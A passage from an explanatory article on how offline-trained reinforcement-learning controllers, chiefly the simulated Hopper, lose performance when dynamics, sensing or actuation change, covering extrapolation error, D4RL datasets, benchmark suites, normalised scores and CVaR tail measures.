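# How robot control policies trained on fixed data hold up when the test environment changes

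## Controllers trained on fixed data and what can change at test time

A robot control policy is a rule that turns what a robot senses into commands for its motors. Many current policies are neural networks, and engineers often train them by reinforcement learning. The robot, or a simulation of it, tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to increase that reward. Trial and error is expensive on a real machine and sometimes dangerous. An offline-trained policy instead learns from existing recordings, made by an older controller or a person operating the robot, and doesn't interact with the robot during training. When the policy is then used, conditions may differ from those in the recordings. The robot may be carrying a load or standing on a wet floor, or one of its motors may have weakened. Researchers have begun to measure how much performance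 offline-trained policies lose under such changes.

### A one-legged hopper

One of the simplest robots in this research is a simulated leg that hops. The Farama Foundation's *Hopper*, the reference page for the simulation, describes a flat figure made of a torso, thigh, leg and foot, joined by three hinges. Its *state* is a list of eleven numbers: the height and tilt of the torso, the angles of the three hinges, and six velocities. An *action* is three numbers between −1 and 1, one torque for each hinge. After each action the simulator advances by 0.008 seconds and returns a new state and a *reward*:

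reward = 1 + forward speed − 0.001 × (sum of the squared torques)

The hopper earns the 1 only while upright. A *transition* is a record of one step's state, action, reward and next state, usually written (s, a, r, s′). An *episode* lasts at most 1,000 steps, or eight seconds. It ends early if the torso sinks to a height of 0.7 or tilts by 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the episode.

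A fall therefore lowers the total reward mainly because the robot misses the rewards it would have collected afterwards. A hopper that moves at 2 metres per second for the full eight seconds collects just under 3,000. If it moves with the same gait but falls after 200 steps, it collects about 600, less than the roughly 1,000 it would earn by standing still.

### Learning from a recording

The simplest way to learn from recorded data is *behaviour cloning*, which trains a network to predict the recorded action from the state that preceded it, without using rewards. The controller or person that produced the recorded actions is called the *behaviour policy*, and the network learns to copy its poor actions as well as its good ones.

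Small copying errors can also grow over an episode. *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial by Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), restates a known bound on the expected number of wrong actions in an episode of H steps. If the clone learned from optimal actions and errs with probability ε on states like those in the dataset, the best possible guarantee is a constant plus H²ε. If the learner could run its own policy and obtain correct actions for the states it reached, the guarantee would tighten to a constant plus Hε. For the hopper, with H = 1,000 and ε = 0.0001, the two guarantees are 100 and 0.1 wrong actions, leaving the constants aside. They differ because a single mistake can tip the hopper into a posture that the recording does not contain, where the error rate ε no longer applies and the clone may go on erring until the episode ends. The bound is an upper limit, and a real clone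 may do much better.

*Offline reinforcement learning* also uses the recorded rewards. It aims to learn a policy that outperforms the behaviour policy, so the learned policy must sometimes act differently. Levine and colleagues describe the difficulty as answering "what if" questions, such as what would have happened if the hopper had pushed harder at a given point.

Most methods answer with a value function Q(s, a), an estimate of the return still to come if the robot takes action a in state s and follows the policy π afterwards. For every recorded transition, training pulls Q(s, a) towards the target

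r + γ Q(s′, π(s′))

where γ, the discount factor, is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The state, action, reward and next state all come from the dataset. The action π(s′) does not. It is whatever the policy under training would do in the next state, and the recording may hold nothing like it.

*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) introduced the term *extrapolation error* for the errors a neural network makes when it estimates the value of actions far from the training data. These estimates can be much too high or too low. Training steers the policy towards actions with high estimates, so it favours actions that the network overrates. The inflated estimates then enter the training targets for earlier states and spread. An online learner would try the overrated action, and its estimate would come down after the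 hopper fell. Training on fixed data doesn't allow this correction because the action is never tried.

Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated the problem on the hopper with the simulation unchanged. They trained a standard algorithm, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), on a million transitions from an expert, but its value estimates diverged and it failed to learn. In another experiment, two DDPG learners trained on identical data, but only one controlled the robot that produced it. The other did much worse in every trial, so the quality of the data is unlikely to be the cause.

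The main remedies for extrapolation error intervene at different points. Fujimoto and colleagues' method, *batch-constrained deep Q-learning* (BCQ), restricts the actions the policy can choose. A generative model trained on the dataset proposes n actions similar to those the behaviour policy would take in the same state, a second network may adjust each proposal by at most Φ, and the policy takes the candidate with the highest Q-value. BCQ is essentially behaviour cloning when n = 1 and Φ = 0, and it approaches ordinary Q-learning, with the same extrapolation error, when n and Φ are very large.

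TD3+BC has the same aim but is simpler. It adds a term to the training objective of an online algorithm, twin-delayed DDPG (TD3), to keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour (summarised in Ayabe, Otomo and colleagues, 2024, *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations*). *Implicit Q-learning* (IQL) instead changes the value update. It removes the learned policy from the target and uses the values of actions in the dataset, so training never has to estimate the value of an unseen action. This approach is known as in-sample learning.

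Pessimistic methods estimate the value of actions outside the data but lower those estimates. *Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Armengol Urpí, Curi and Krause, 2021) describes two versions: one learns a lower bound on Q, and the other learns a model of the robot and subtracts a penalty from the reward wherever that model is uncertain. All these remedies treat an action outside the data as a risk, a conservative principle that *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ni, Jain and colleagues, 2026) identifies as the dominant one in the field.

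### The D4RL datasets

How much the conservative principle helps a policy depends on what the dataset contains. Much of the published work uses *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), a collection of datasets built so that researchers could compare algorithms on common data. Each task pairs a dataset with a simulator for evaluation, because a new policy takes actions that are not in the dataset, and Fu and colleagues considered the methods for scoring a policy from logged data alone too unreliable.

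For the hopper, the behaviour policies come from soft actor-critic (SAC), an online reinforcement learning algorithm, stopped at different stages of its training.

| Dataset | Behaviour policy | Hopper transitions |
|---|---|---|
| random | an untrained network | 1,000,000 |
| medium | SAC, stopped partway through training | 1,000,000 |
| medium-replay | every policy that SAC passed through on its way to the medium level | 200,920 |
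| medium-expert | equal parts medium and expert | 2,000,000 |
| expert | SAC, trained to expert level | 1,000,000 |

Fu and colleagues don't list a separate expert dataset for the hopper. The description in the last row comes from *D4RL (MuJoCo)*, a documentation page for the reinforcement learning toolkit DI-engine.

"Medium" and "expert" thus describe the skill of the behaviour policy, not the dataset's *coverage*, which is how much of the relevant range of states and actions it contains. Greater skill does not always mean broader coverage, because medium-replay data include the varied, clumsy behaviour of early training, while a skilled policy repeats much the same behaviour.

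The labels also mean different things in different collections. In *Minari*, Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues (2026) still call D4RL the default benchmark, but its datasets depend on simulation software that nobody maintains. Their library, Minari, offers regenerated versions of D4RL's navigation and manipulation tasks, and new locomotion datasets at simple, medium and expert levels. The new experts are stronger. On Walker2d, a two-legged robot similar to the hopper, they earn 1.49 times the return of D4RL's reference expert. The Farama Foundation's *Expert*, the page for the new hopper dataset, lists 999,164 steps in 1,086 episodes. That averages about 920 of a possible 1,000 steps per episode, so most of the recording is fast, upright hopping.

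### Two kinds of shift

A policy trained offline can encounter unfamiliar conditions in two quite different ways, and researchers use the phrase "natural distribution shift" for both. Armengol Urpí and colleagues, for example, use it for changes caused by the policy itself.

*Policy-induced shift* is the difference between the states in the dataset and those the learned policy visits when the environment is unchanged. Suppose the medium hopper data contain only cautious hops, and offline training produces a policy that pushes off harder. The torso then pitches forward at a speed that appears nowhere in the data, even though the leg's mass and the floor are the same. The H² bound and extrapolation error both concern this shift, and the conservative remedies are meant to limit it.

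An *environment perturbation* is a change in the test environment's dynamics, sensing, actuation, timing or appearance. The hopper simulation reads the robot's body from a model file, so an experimenter can substitute a file with a heavier torso. The same torques in the same state then lead to a different next state. On a real robot arm, the change might be a moved camera. The *nominal environment* is the unperturbed environment in which the data were recorded. Ni and colleagues make the same distinction in different terms, separating "test-time condition change" from unfamiliar states that a policy reaches in an unchanged environment.

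Fujimoto and colleagues' analysis of BCQ shows when a policy's value, computed from the data, equals its true value for every reward function. For finite sets of states and actions, this holds exactly when the transition probabilities in the data match those of the environment at every state and action the policy reaches. In a deterministic environment, a policy meets this condition by keeping to recorded transitions, which is the reason for constraining it to the data. If the robot's torso is heavier at test time, the condition fails even at the recorded states and actions. The value estimates are then for the robot with the original torso, even if the policy never leaves the dataset, and keeping the policy closer to the data does not correct them.

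The two shifts can also occur together. A heavier torso changes the hopper's physics, which puts it in postures that are missing from the training data.

Standard offline benchmarks measure only the policy-induced part, by design. Younis and colleagues treat any mismatch between the recording and test environments as a fault in the experiment, and they warn that a changed time limit or a different simulator version is enough to make scores incomparable. Minari rebuilds the original environment for evaluation by default. This is sound practice for comparing learning algorithms, but it means that a high benchmark score doesn't show how a controller would perform with the heavier torso.

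A *natural perturbation* is a change in the environment that nobody chose in order to harm the policy, such as a worn gearbox or a heavier payload than usual. An *adversarial perturbation* is one found by searching for changes that lower the policy's return.

Ayabe and colleagues test legged robots under both random and adversarial changes to joint torque. They multiply each joint's torque by 1 + δ, with a separate δ between −ε and ε for each joint. In the random condition, they draw each δ uniformly from that range. With ε = 0.3, one of the hopper's joints might deliver 80% of the commanded torque and another 115%, as might happen with imperfect motors. In the adversarial condition, an algorithm called differential evolution chooses the δ values from the same range. It keeps a population of candidate perturbations, combines old ones to form new ones, runs the trained policy under each, and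 retains those that reduce the average reward.

Both conditions place the same limit on each joint but select combinations within those limits differently. The random draw represents faults that a robot might plausibly develop, while the search looks for the most damaging combination, which ordinary wear might produce very rarely. Withstanding the search is therefore a hard test, but failing it does not show how often a policy would fail in use.

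### Why fixed data make a changed environment hard

Engineers with a simulator can prepare a policy for change by varying the conditions during training. One common technique, domain randomisation, varies friction and other parameters throughout training, so the policy has to succeed on many slightly different robots. Adversarial training adds harmful perturbations while the policy learns. Both techniques require interaction with an environment during training. An offline learner cannot try the changed robot, and its dataset may come from only one robot on one floor.

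Policies trained on fixed data can handle small sensor errors more easily than motor faults. Ayabe and colleagues point out that a small sensor error usually leaves the right action almost unchanged, so it helps to train a policy whose output varies smoothly with its input. A motor fault changes the right action, and to learn the new one from fixed data, a policy needs examples in which the behaviour policy had already adapted to the fault, including the resulting rewards and next states. Such examples are rarely practical to collect.

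The conservative remedies can then make it harder for the policy to compensate. Suppose that in some state of the hopper the recorded thigh torques cluster around 0.6, and that the thigh motor now delivers only 70% of what the policy commands. To produce the old motion, the policy must command about 0.86. BCQ's generative model will seldom generate that value, and the extra term in TD3+BC discourages it. Even if the data contain a few actions near 0.86, they were recorded with a healthy motor and probably overshot, so training would tend to steer the policy away from them.

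Training data that cover a wide range of states offer partial protection. If the data include stumbles and recoveries, they may include a useful response for the state the hopper is in after a perturbation knocks it off balance. This helps with unfamiliar states but not with altered physics. Recordings from several robots with different masses or motors, where they exist, would address the physics directly.

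In a position paper, Ni and colleagues propose a different approach, which is to give the policy a memory of recent interaction and enough freedom to try actions outside the data and correct itself. A typical offline-trained policy acts on the current state alone, so it cannot detect that its last ten commands produced less motion than they should have. On a physical robot, a failed trial can mean a fall, but Ni and colleagues argue that an adaptive policy can remain risk-averse while it uses new evidence. A policy trained on one hopper faces a further difficulty. Its dataset contains no history in which a weak motor explains the missing motion, so any adjustment has to come from generalisation or from trials on the damaged robot.

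## How a perturbation test is run and scored

A perturbation test measures how much performance a policy loses when the robot or its environment changes. The experimenter trains the policy only on data from the nominal environment, freezes its weights, and runs it in that environment to get a baseline. The experimenter then changes the setup, usually one factor at a time, such as gravity, and runs the same policy for another set of episodes.

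*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is a library for testing offline and online methods under the same set of perturbations. The researchers train each method five times, using a different random seed each time. The seed fixes the random choices made in training, such as the network's starting weights. They then run each frozen policy for 20 episodes per condition and average its return over those episodes. The method's result is the average across the five policies.

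The two averages reduce different kinds of random variation. Twenty episodes of one policy show how that policy behaves, but they reveal little about what the same algorithm would produce if someone trained it again. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four of the five trained hoppers score 80 and the fifth scores 10. The mean is 66, which matches none of them, and running more episodes would not change that. Chen and colleagues therefore compute their margins of error by resampling the seeds, not the episodes. Averaging over episodes also hides whether a policy had twenty mediocre runs or a mixture of good runs and early falls. Tail measures such as CVaR, the mean return of the worst fraction of episodes, preserve this difference.

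Chen and colleagues use the same evaluation seed in every condition, so the nominal and perturbed episodes start alike and less of the difference between them comes from lucky starts. They also test the final version of each network, except for one method that has its own rule for keeping the best version. Performance goes up and down during training, so choosing the version with the highest test score would overstate how well a method performs. If that score came from perturbed episodes, the policy would also no longer be unprepared for the change.

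### What changes, by how much and for how long

A perturbation can enter at several points between the robot and its policy. The examples in the first four rows are settings Chen and colleagues use on the hopper.

| Where it enters | What it alters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | the next state that follows from a given state and action | motors at 80% of normal strength |
| Observation | the readings that reach the policy | random errors with a standard deviation of 0.10 |
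| Action | the command on its way to the motors | 0.05 added to every command |
| Timing | when readings arrive or commands take effect | commands that take effect one step (8 ms) late |
| Appearance | the camera image or the layout of the scene | a blurred image |

The hopper has no camera, so changes in appearance matter mainly for robot arms that work from images, which are tested in benchmarks such as LIBERO-Plus. The table omits rewards because a frozen policy no longer uses them. Chen and colleagues therefore study corrupted rewards by introducing them during training and then testing the policy in the nominal environment.

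The categories overlap. Ayabe and colleagues call their scaling of joint torques an action perturbation, while Chen and colleagues scale the strength of the motor itself and classify that as a dynamics perturbation. The joint receives much the same torque either way. How a perturbation is implemented can matter more than its label. For example, the simulator limits hopper commands to the range from −1 to 1. If a policy already commands 1, an error of +0.1 has no effect when added before the limit is applied, but raises the command to 1.1 when added afterwards.

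Experimenters set the size of a perturbation as a multiple of the nominal value, in physical units such as newtons or milliseconds, or, for sensors, relative to how much each reading normally varies. This choice is important for sensor noise because the same numerical error can be large for one reading and small for another. A typical error of 0.10 radians in the hopper's tilt is half the tilt that ends the episode, while an error of 0.10 metres per second in a forward speed of 2 metres per second is only 5%. Scaling the noise to each reading's standard deviation, as Chen and colleagues also do, avoids this imbalance.

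Perturbation sizes often form a grid that is symmetrical around the nominal value. In the main comparison in *RobustRLlib*, the hopper's gravity, body shape and motor strength are each set to 0.9 and 1.1 times nominal at the mildest of four levels, and to 0.6 and 1.4 times nominal at the harshest. A range can also come from a working robot. For a test that changes several factors at once, Chen and colleagues give the hopper ranges from OmniH2O, a control system for humanoid robots, including body-part masses between 0.81 and 1.17 times nominal. For a camera-guided arm, they measured a delay of 83 milliseconds and command errors of 0.020 radians on the real hardware. Both fall on the second of the grid's four levels, so the two upper levels are harsher than the conditions on that machine.

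Tests also differ in how long a perturbation value lasts. A simulator can draw a new sensor error at every step, draw one at the start of each episode and hold it, or use the same value in all episodes. Errors that change at every step partly cancel because the robot's inertia smooths them out, whereas a constant offset of the same size keeps pushing the robot the same way. Physical properties such as mass usually stay constant for at least an episode. If the simulator draws a new mass for each episode, the 20 episodes come from 20 different robots, and the spread in their returns reflects differences between the robots as well as chance. Some tests vary the perturbation on a schedule. Chen and colleagues gradually weaken the hopper's motors from full strength to 80% over 1,000 steps, and in another condition they push its torso with 60 newtons for 12 steps out of every 250.

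Adversarial perturbations complicate comparisons between policies further, because the search for a perturbation depends on the policy under attack. Two policies tested under the same perturbation limit therefore face different perturbations.

### The normalised score

Raw returns are hard to compare across robots. An expert earns about 3,200 on the hopper and about 12,100 on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Most offline work therefore uses the normalised score that Fu and colleagues introduced with D4RL:

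score = 100 × (average return − random return) / (expert return − random return)

The random return is the average over 100 episodes of an agent that picks its actions uniformly at random, and the expert return comes from a specialist in the task. Returns are computed without the discount factor γ used in training. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that all datasets for one robot share the same two reference values. A hopper policy trained on random data is therefore scored on the same scale as one trained on expert data.

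For the hopper, the anchors are −20.27 and 3234.3. A policy with an average return of 1,500 scores

100 × (1,500 + 20.27) / (3,234.3 + 20.27) ≈ 46.7

and each point is worth about 32.5 units of return. Chen and colleagues don't clip the score, so it can go above 100 or below 0.

A hopper that stands still for the whole episode scores 31, while one that hops at 2 metres per second but falls after 200 steps scores only 19. A score of 46.7 therefore does not mean that the robot completed 46.7% of the task. If a heavier torso makes a good hopper stand still, its score of 31 looks like partial success.

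The anchors stay the same when the environment changes, at least in Chen and colleagues' tests. The drop in score under stronger gravity therefore reflects both the policy's failure to adjust and the added difficulty of hopping for any controller. To separate the two, an experimenter would need to train a specialist in the changed environment and measure its score there.

The meaning of a score of 100 also varies across tasks. On the hopper, it is the return of D4RL's expert. D4RL has no published pair of reference returns for LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, so Chen and colleagues set 100 at the nominal return of a policy trained with implicit Q-learning. Averaging scores across the two tasks therefore mixes comparisons with an expert and with an ordinary offline method.

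### Degradation in points, percentage loss and retention

S₀ is the score in the nominal environment, and S₁ is the score in the perturbed one. Degradation in points is S₀ − S₁, and percentage loss is 100 × (S₀ − S₁)/S₀. Retention is S₁/S₀, the share of the nominal score that remains. Chen and colleagues use retention for the camera-guided arm, whose retention is 0.33 under the strongest image blur they tested.

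Percentage loss and retention carry the same information, so they always rank policies the same way. Loss measured in points can rank them differently, as two invented policies show.

| Policy (invented numbers) | Nominal score | Perturbed score | Loss in points | Percentage loss | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 30 | 33% | 0.67 |
| B | 40 | 20 | 20 | 50% | 0.50 |

B loses fewer points than A, partly because it started with a lower score, but A keeps a larger share of its original score. Neither measure is enough to decide which policy to put on the robot. For someone who expects the perturbed conditions, the perturbed score matters most. A third policy whose score fell from 30 to 29 would beat A and B on both measures but would still hop much worse than A in the changed environment.

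Ratios are unreliable when scores are close to zero. A policy that falls from 2 to 1 has lost 50% of its score, but on the hopper that difference is about 33 units of return and could easily come from chance. Ratios are also misleading when scores are negative, since a policy that falls from −2 to −4 has a retention of 2, as if its performance had doubled. Negative scores do occur. In *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024), a policy trained only in the nominal environment averaged a return of −546 in the worst HalfCheetah environment, which is about −2 on the D4RL scale and worse than random actions.

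Retention also depends on where zero falls on the scale. For LunarLander, Chen and colleagues set the anchors at −213.9 and 136.9. If a perturbation cuts a policy's return from 100 to −40, retention is −0.4 on the raw returns but 0.55 on the normalised scores, which fall from 89.5 to 49.6. The loss in points doesn't depend on the zero, because moving it shifts both scores equally. If a paper reports both the nominal and the perturbed score, readers can calculate all three measures and notice when a ratio doesn't make sense.

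### Four benchmark suites

Several groups have published ready-made perturbations so that others can run comparable tests. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) presents the Real-World RL Suite, which is based on problems that arise in working machines. RRLS (Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite), by Zouitine and colleagues, focuses on changes to the physics. *ODRL* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tests how a learner transfers from one set of dynamics to another. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) offers more than sixty tasks with disturbances at nearly every point of the control loop.

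| Suite | What changes | What the learner has before the test | Offline-trained policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-World RL Suite (combined tasks) | physical parameters, noise, delays, repeated actions, stuck or dropped sensors | the disturbed system itself | not a defined test of them |
| RRLS | masses and friction, or outside forces | the nominal environment or, for most methods, the changed ones too | none |
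| ODRL | friction, gravity, joint range, body shape, maze layout | ample nominal data and a little from the changed environment | yes, but with data from the changed environment |
| Robust-Gymnasium | readings, rewards, commands, the robot's body, its surroundings | an environment with or without the disturbance | none among the main baselines |

Chen and colleagues list the Real-World RL Suite as the only one of the four that evaluates delays, and Robust-Gymnasium as the only one that evaluates changes to the scene. For an offline-trained policy, though, the third column matters more than how much the second covers.

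The Real-World RL Suite's combined tasks are designed to test how hard it is to learn control when many difficulties occur together. Both learners that Dulac-Arnold and colleagues tried performed drastically worse, even at the mildest setting. These results don't show how a policy trained on clean data would perform. Two of the difficulties, delayed rewards and extra state dimensions, cannot apply to a frozen policy, because it no longer uses rewards and its number of inputs is fixed. A hopper network with eleven inputs, for example, cannot accept a twelfth. The noise, sensor faults and other delays would work on a frozen policy without modification.

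RRLS is closer to the procedure described above. Each robot comes with an *uncertainty set*, the environments a robust method is supposed to handle. The hopper's largest set varies floor friction, torso mass and thigh mass. Zouitine and colleagues divide each range into evenly spaced values and test every combination, so ten values per parameter would make 1,000 environments. They run five episodes per environment for each of ten seeds, and report the average return over the set and the worst-case return, which is the lowest average return in any environment. Averages over so few episodes are noisy, so the lowest of many tends to fall below the true minimum.

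The RRLS baselines all learn online, for five million steps. The closest to an unprepared policy is the one trained with TD3 in the nominal environment alone. RRLS normalises scores differently from D4RL, with 0 set to TD3's result and 1 to the result of M2TD3, a method that trains against the most harmful parameters it can find. A score of 1 can still be a very poor result. On the hopper, M2TD3's worst-case return is 274 and TD3's is 69, or about 9 and 3 on the D4RL scale. Both returns are lower than a hopper would earn by standing upright for 300 steps.

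ODRL is the only one of the four built to include offline training. In one of its settings, the learner trains entirely on recordings, some of which come from the changed environment. For the legged robots, the recordings from the changed environment contain 5,000 transitions, compared with about a million in a typical D4RL dataset. If the learner can interact with the changed environment instead, it gets 100,000 steps. ODRL therefore measures how well a method uses a small amount of data from the changed environment, not how well it copes without any.

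Lyu and colleagues score performance only in the changed environment, so their headline results don't show how much performance dropped. They do give random and expert returns for each changed environment, so their scores can account for what is achievable there. On two tasks they also plotted performance in both the original and changed environments and found no consistent relation between them. Some methods did well in the original environment and badly in the changed one, and one method did the reverse. Every method in that comparison had used data from both environments, so the finding may not apply to frozen policies, but it is a reason not to use the original environment's score as a substitute for the changed one's. The size of a change didn't reliably predict performance either, since almost all methods did quite well on a four-legged robot whose ankle joints were restricted at the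 level labelled "hard".

Gu and colleagues apply the disturbance during both training and testing in their *in-training* tests, and only after training in their *post-training* tests, as in the frozen-policy procedure. On HalfCheetah, performance fell quickly as random errors in the readings or commands grew, especially in the post-training tests. These policies were trained with standard online algorithms. An offline-trained policy is in the post-training position by default, because its recordings end before the disturbance begins.

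None of the four suites includes a basic test of a policy trained offline on nominal data and then frozen, although RRLS and Robust-Gymnasium supply environments where anyone could run one. Ayabe et al. and Chen et al. have run such tests.

### How the range and the weights shape an average

A single robustness score is an average over test conditions that researchers chose. In Zouitine and colleagues' largest hopper set, torso mass runs from 0.1 to 3.0, but the listed nominal value is 3.53. By those figures, every hopper in the test has a lighter torso than the original, so the average doesn't show how a policy performs when the robot carries a load. Friction on HalfCheetah runs from 0.1 to 4.0, with a nominal value of 0.4. About nine tenths of that range is above nominal, so evenly spaced values give floors more slippery than normal less than a tenth of the weight in the average.

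Multipliers have a similar asymmetry. Halving and doubling are equally large changes in proportion, but 0.5 is much closer to 1 than 2 is. Chen and colleagues sample some multipliers on a logarithmic scale for this reason. Lyu and colleagues use 0.1, 0.5, 2 and 5 times the nominal gravity and friction, with two values on each side of nominal but a much wider range than the 0.6 to 1.4 of the *RobustRLlib* grid. Gravity tests in two papers can therefore be very different.

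The width of the range can also decide which policy comes out ahead. The scores below are invented.

| Gravity, relative to nominal | Policy C | Policy D |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 1.1 | 90 | 65 |
| 0.8 and 1.2 | 70 | 63 |
| 0.7 and 1.3 | 40 | 60 |
| 0.6 and 1.4 | 20 | 56 |

Over the whole grid, D leads by 61 to 55. If the experimenter had stopped at 0.8 and 1.2, C would have led by 80 to 64. The equal weights matter as much as the range. Suppose a robot spends 60% of its time in the conditions of the first row, and 25%, 10% and 5% in the others. C's expected score is then 76.5 and D's is 63.6, so C leads again. An equal-weight average estimates performance in use only if all the conditions are equally likely, and mild changes are usually more common than severe ones. But someone who worries about rare, expensive falls may want to give the bottom row more weight than its frequency alone would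 justify.

Averaging over several tasks introduces further weights. Chen and colleagues average the settings within each factor, then the factors within each task, then the tasks. This prevents a task with many settings from dominating, but it weights individual settings unequally. Their offline comparison has 110 perturbed settings across six tasks. The task in which a robot hand opens a door has only eight of these settings (7%) but receives a sixth of the total weight. One setting of the door's latch friction counts three times as much as one setting of gravity in the hopper task.

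The same level label can mean different severities in different tasks. In a navigation maze, the mildest level cuts motor strength to 0.4 of nominal, a larger cut than the harshest level on the hopper. A pooled "level 1" score therefore combines results from a slightly weakened hopper and a severely weakened maze robot. Chen and colleagues also report results for each setting, so a reader who knows which changes a particular robot will meet can average only the relevant results.

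## Average return, tail return and how they come apart

An average over episodes can hide rare failures, just as an average over test conditions can hide one bad condition. Suppose a hopper earns 3,000 when it stays upright and 600 when it falls early. If it falls in 5% of episodes, its average return is 2,880, only 4% less than if it never fell. That 4% drop understates the problem if each fall damages the robot, because someone would have to repair it once every twenty episodes on average.

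### The mean of the worst episodes

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR), a measure common in finance, averages only the worst fraction α of outcomes. Armengol Urpí and colleagues compute it from the quantiles of the return:

CVaR_α = (1/α) ∫₀^α Z(τ) dτ

Z(τ) is the return that separates the worst fraction τ of episodes from the rest, so Z(0.05) marks off the worst 5%. The integral adds up these quantiles from the worst episode to level α, and dividing by α gives their mean. The 0.1-CVaR is therefore the mean return of the worst tenth of episodes. With α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary average return, and as α approaches 0, it approaches the lowest possible return.

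For the hopper that falls in 5% of episodes, half of the worst tenth of episodes are falls and half are normal. Its 0.1-CVaR is therefore (600 + 3,000)/2 = 1,800, 40% lower than if it never fell. The same arithmetic gives the values for other fall rates.

| Episodes with a fall (invented numbers) | Average return | 0.1-CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 1% | 2,976 | 2,760 |
| 5% | 2,880 | 1,800 |
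| 10% | 2,760 | 600 |
| 20% | 2,520 | 600 |

Up to a fall rate of 10%, each extra fall lowers the 0.1-CVaR ten times as much as it lowers the average, because the same loss is spread over a tenth as many episodes. Above 10%, the worst tenth of episodes are all falls, so the 0.1-CVaR stays at 600 even if the robot falls more often. The average is more informative in that range, so test results should include both numbers.

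A related measure, *value at risk* (VaR), is the single quantile Z(α). For the hopper that falls 5% of the time, the VaR at α = 0.1 is 3,000, the same as for a hopper that never falls. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, prefer CVaR because VaR does not measure how bad the outcomes beyond the cut-off are.

Some papers, such as *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2025), define CVaR as the average of all returns at or below the VaR. This definition agrees with the quantile formula when returns vary smoothly, but not when many episodes have exactly the same return. In the hopper example, every episode scores 3,000 or less, so the tail would contain all of them and the CVaR would be 2,880. The quantile formula avoids this problem, which matters most for tasks scored only as success or failure.

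### Unlucky episodes and difficult environments

An episode can go badly because the robot started in an awkward posture or because the environment is too hard for the policy. A tail measure can capture either cause, depending on what the experimenter ranks from worst to best.

To measure the *tail over episodes*, the experimenter runs many episodes in one fixed environment and averages the lowest returns. To measure the *tail over environments*, the experimenter computes the average return in each environment, then averages the lowest of these. The worst-case return, as in RRLS, is the single lowest environment average.

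Two hypothetical policies are tested with ten torso masses, one of which is nominal. Policy E falls in 10% of episodes at every mass. Policy F never falls at nine of the masses, including the nominal one, but always falls at the heaviest. As before, the return is 3,000 for an episode without a fall and 600 for an episode with one.

| Measure | Policy E | Policy F |
|---|---|---|
| Average return over all ten masses | 2,760 | 2,760 |
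| 0.1-CVaR over episodes at the nominal mass | 600 | 3,000 |
| 0.1-CVaR over environments | 2,760 | 600 |
| Worst-case return | 2,760 | 600 |

Policies E and F have the same average return but require different precautions. An operator can prevent falls under F by keeping heavy loads off the robot, but under E the robot may fall with any load. Pooling the episodes from all ten masses and taking the worst tenth would hide this difference, because the result is 600 for both.

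The last two rows match only because a tenth of ten environments is one environment. In a set of 1,000 environments, like the RRLS grids, the worst tenth contains 100. The tail over environments then depends less on one extreme combination of mass and friction, or on a few unlucky episodes there. But it also depends on how densely the experimenter samples each part of the range, whereas the worst-case return depends only on which environments are in the set.

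### A car with a speed limit

Armengol Urpí and colleagues built a small example in which the policy with the best average return differs from the one with the best tail return. A car starts from rest and must travel 2.5 units along a line. Every 0.1 seconds, the policy sets an acceleration between −1 and 1. Each step subtracts 10 points, and reaching the goal adds 370. Each step above a speed of 1 also carries a 20% chance of losing another 25 points, which represents the risk of a crash or a speeding ticket.

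The researchers trained one learner, D4PG, to maximise the average return, and another, their own risk-averse actor-critic (RAAC), to maximise the 0.1-CVaR, the average of the worst 10% of returns. Neither learned from a fixed dataset. D4PG accelerated as hard as it could and reached the goal in 24 steps, 13 of them above the speed limit. RAAC stayed below the limit and took 33 steps.

| Policy | Published mean | Published 0.1-CVaR | Calculated mean | Calculated 0.1-CVaR |
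|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast (D4PG) | 79.8 | 15.6 | 65 | −4 |
| Slow (RAAC) | 48.0 | 48.0 | 40 | 40 |

The calculated columns are a separate exercise that uses the stated rewards and step counts, without discounting. Before any fines, the fast policy earns 370 − 240 = 130. It receives an average of 13 × 0.2 = 2.6 fines, which subtract 65 points, so its average return is 65. It receives five or more fines in 9.9% of episodes. These are almost exactly the worst tenth, in which it averages about 5.4 fines, so its 0.1-CVaR is about −4. The slow policy earns 370 − 330 = 40 in every episode.

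The published scores are higher, perhaps because the evaluation counts the last step differently. Scoring the fast policy on 23 steps, 12 of them above the limit, gives a mean of about 80 and a 0.1-CVaR of about 16, close to the published values. Either way, the fast policy has a higher average return but a worse tail return than the slow policy.

Someone who makes thousands of trips and can afford the fines should choose the fast policy, as long as the chance of a fine stays at 20%. If that chance is p, the fast policy's average return is 130 − 325p, which falls below the slow policy's 40 once p passes about 0.28 and reaches zero at p = 0.4. The slow policy still earns 40 because it never reaches speeds at which fines occur. In this example, the policy with the better tail return also performs better when the environment changes.

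A third learner, WCPG, was also meant to maximise the 0.1-CVaR, but it learned the fast policy. WCPG models returns as a bell curve. Armengol Urpí and colleagues explain that 13 risky steps are too few for this to be accurate, and that WCPG therefore underestimates how much the fast policy's returns vary. The bell curve alone can't explain the result, because with the correct mean and variance from the calculation above, it gives the fast policy a 0.1-CVaR of about 2 instead of −4, still far below the slow policy's 40. WCPG's estimate of the variance was probably badly wrong as well.

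### What a good tail guarantees in a changed environment

The link between a good tail and a changed environment has a mathematical basis. Call the full sequence of states, actions and rewards in an episode a *trajectory*, and let Z be its return. CVaR then has a second, equivalent definition, known as its dual form:

CVaR_α = the minimum of E[ξ × Z] over all weights ξ, where 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/α and E[ξ] = 1

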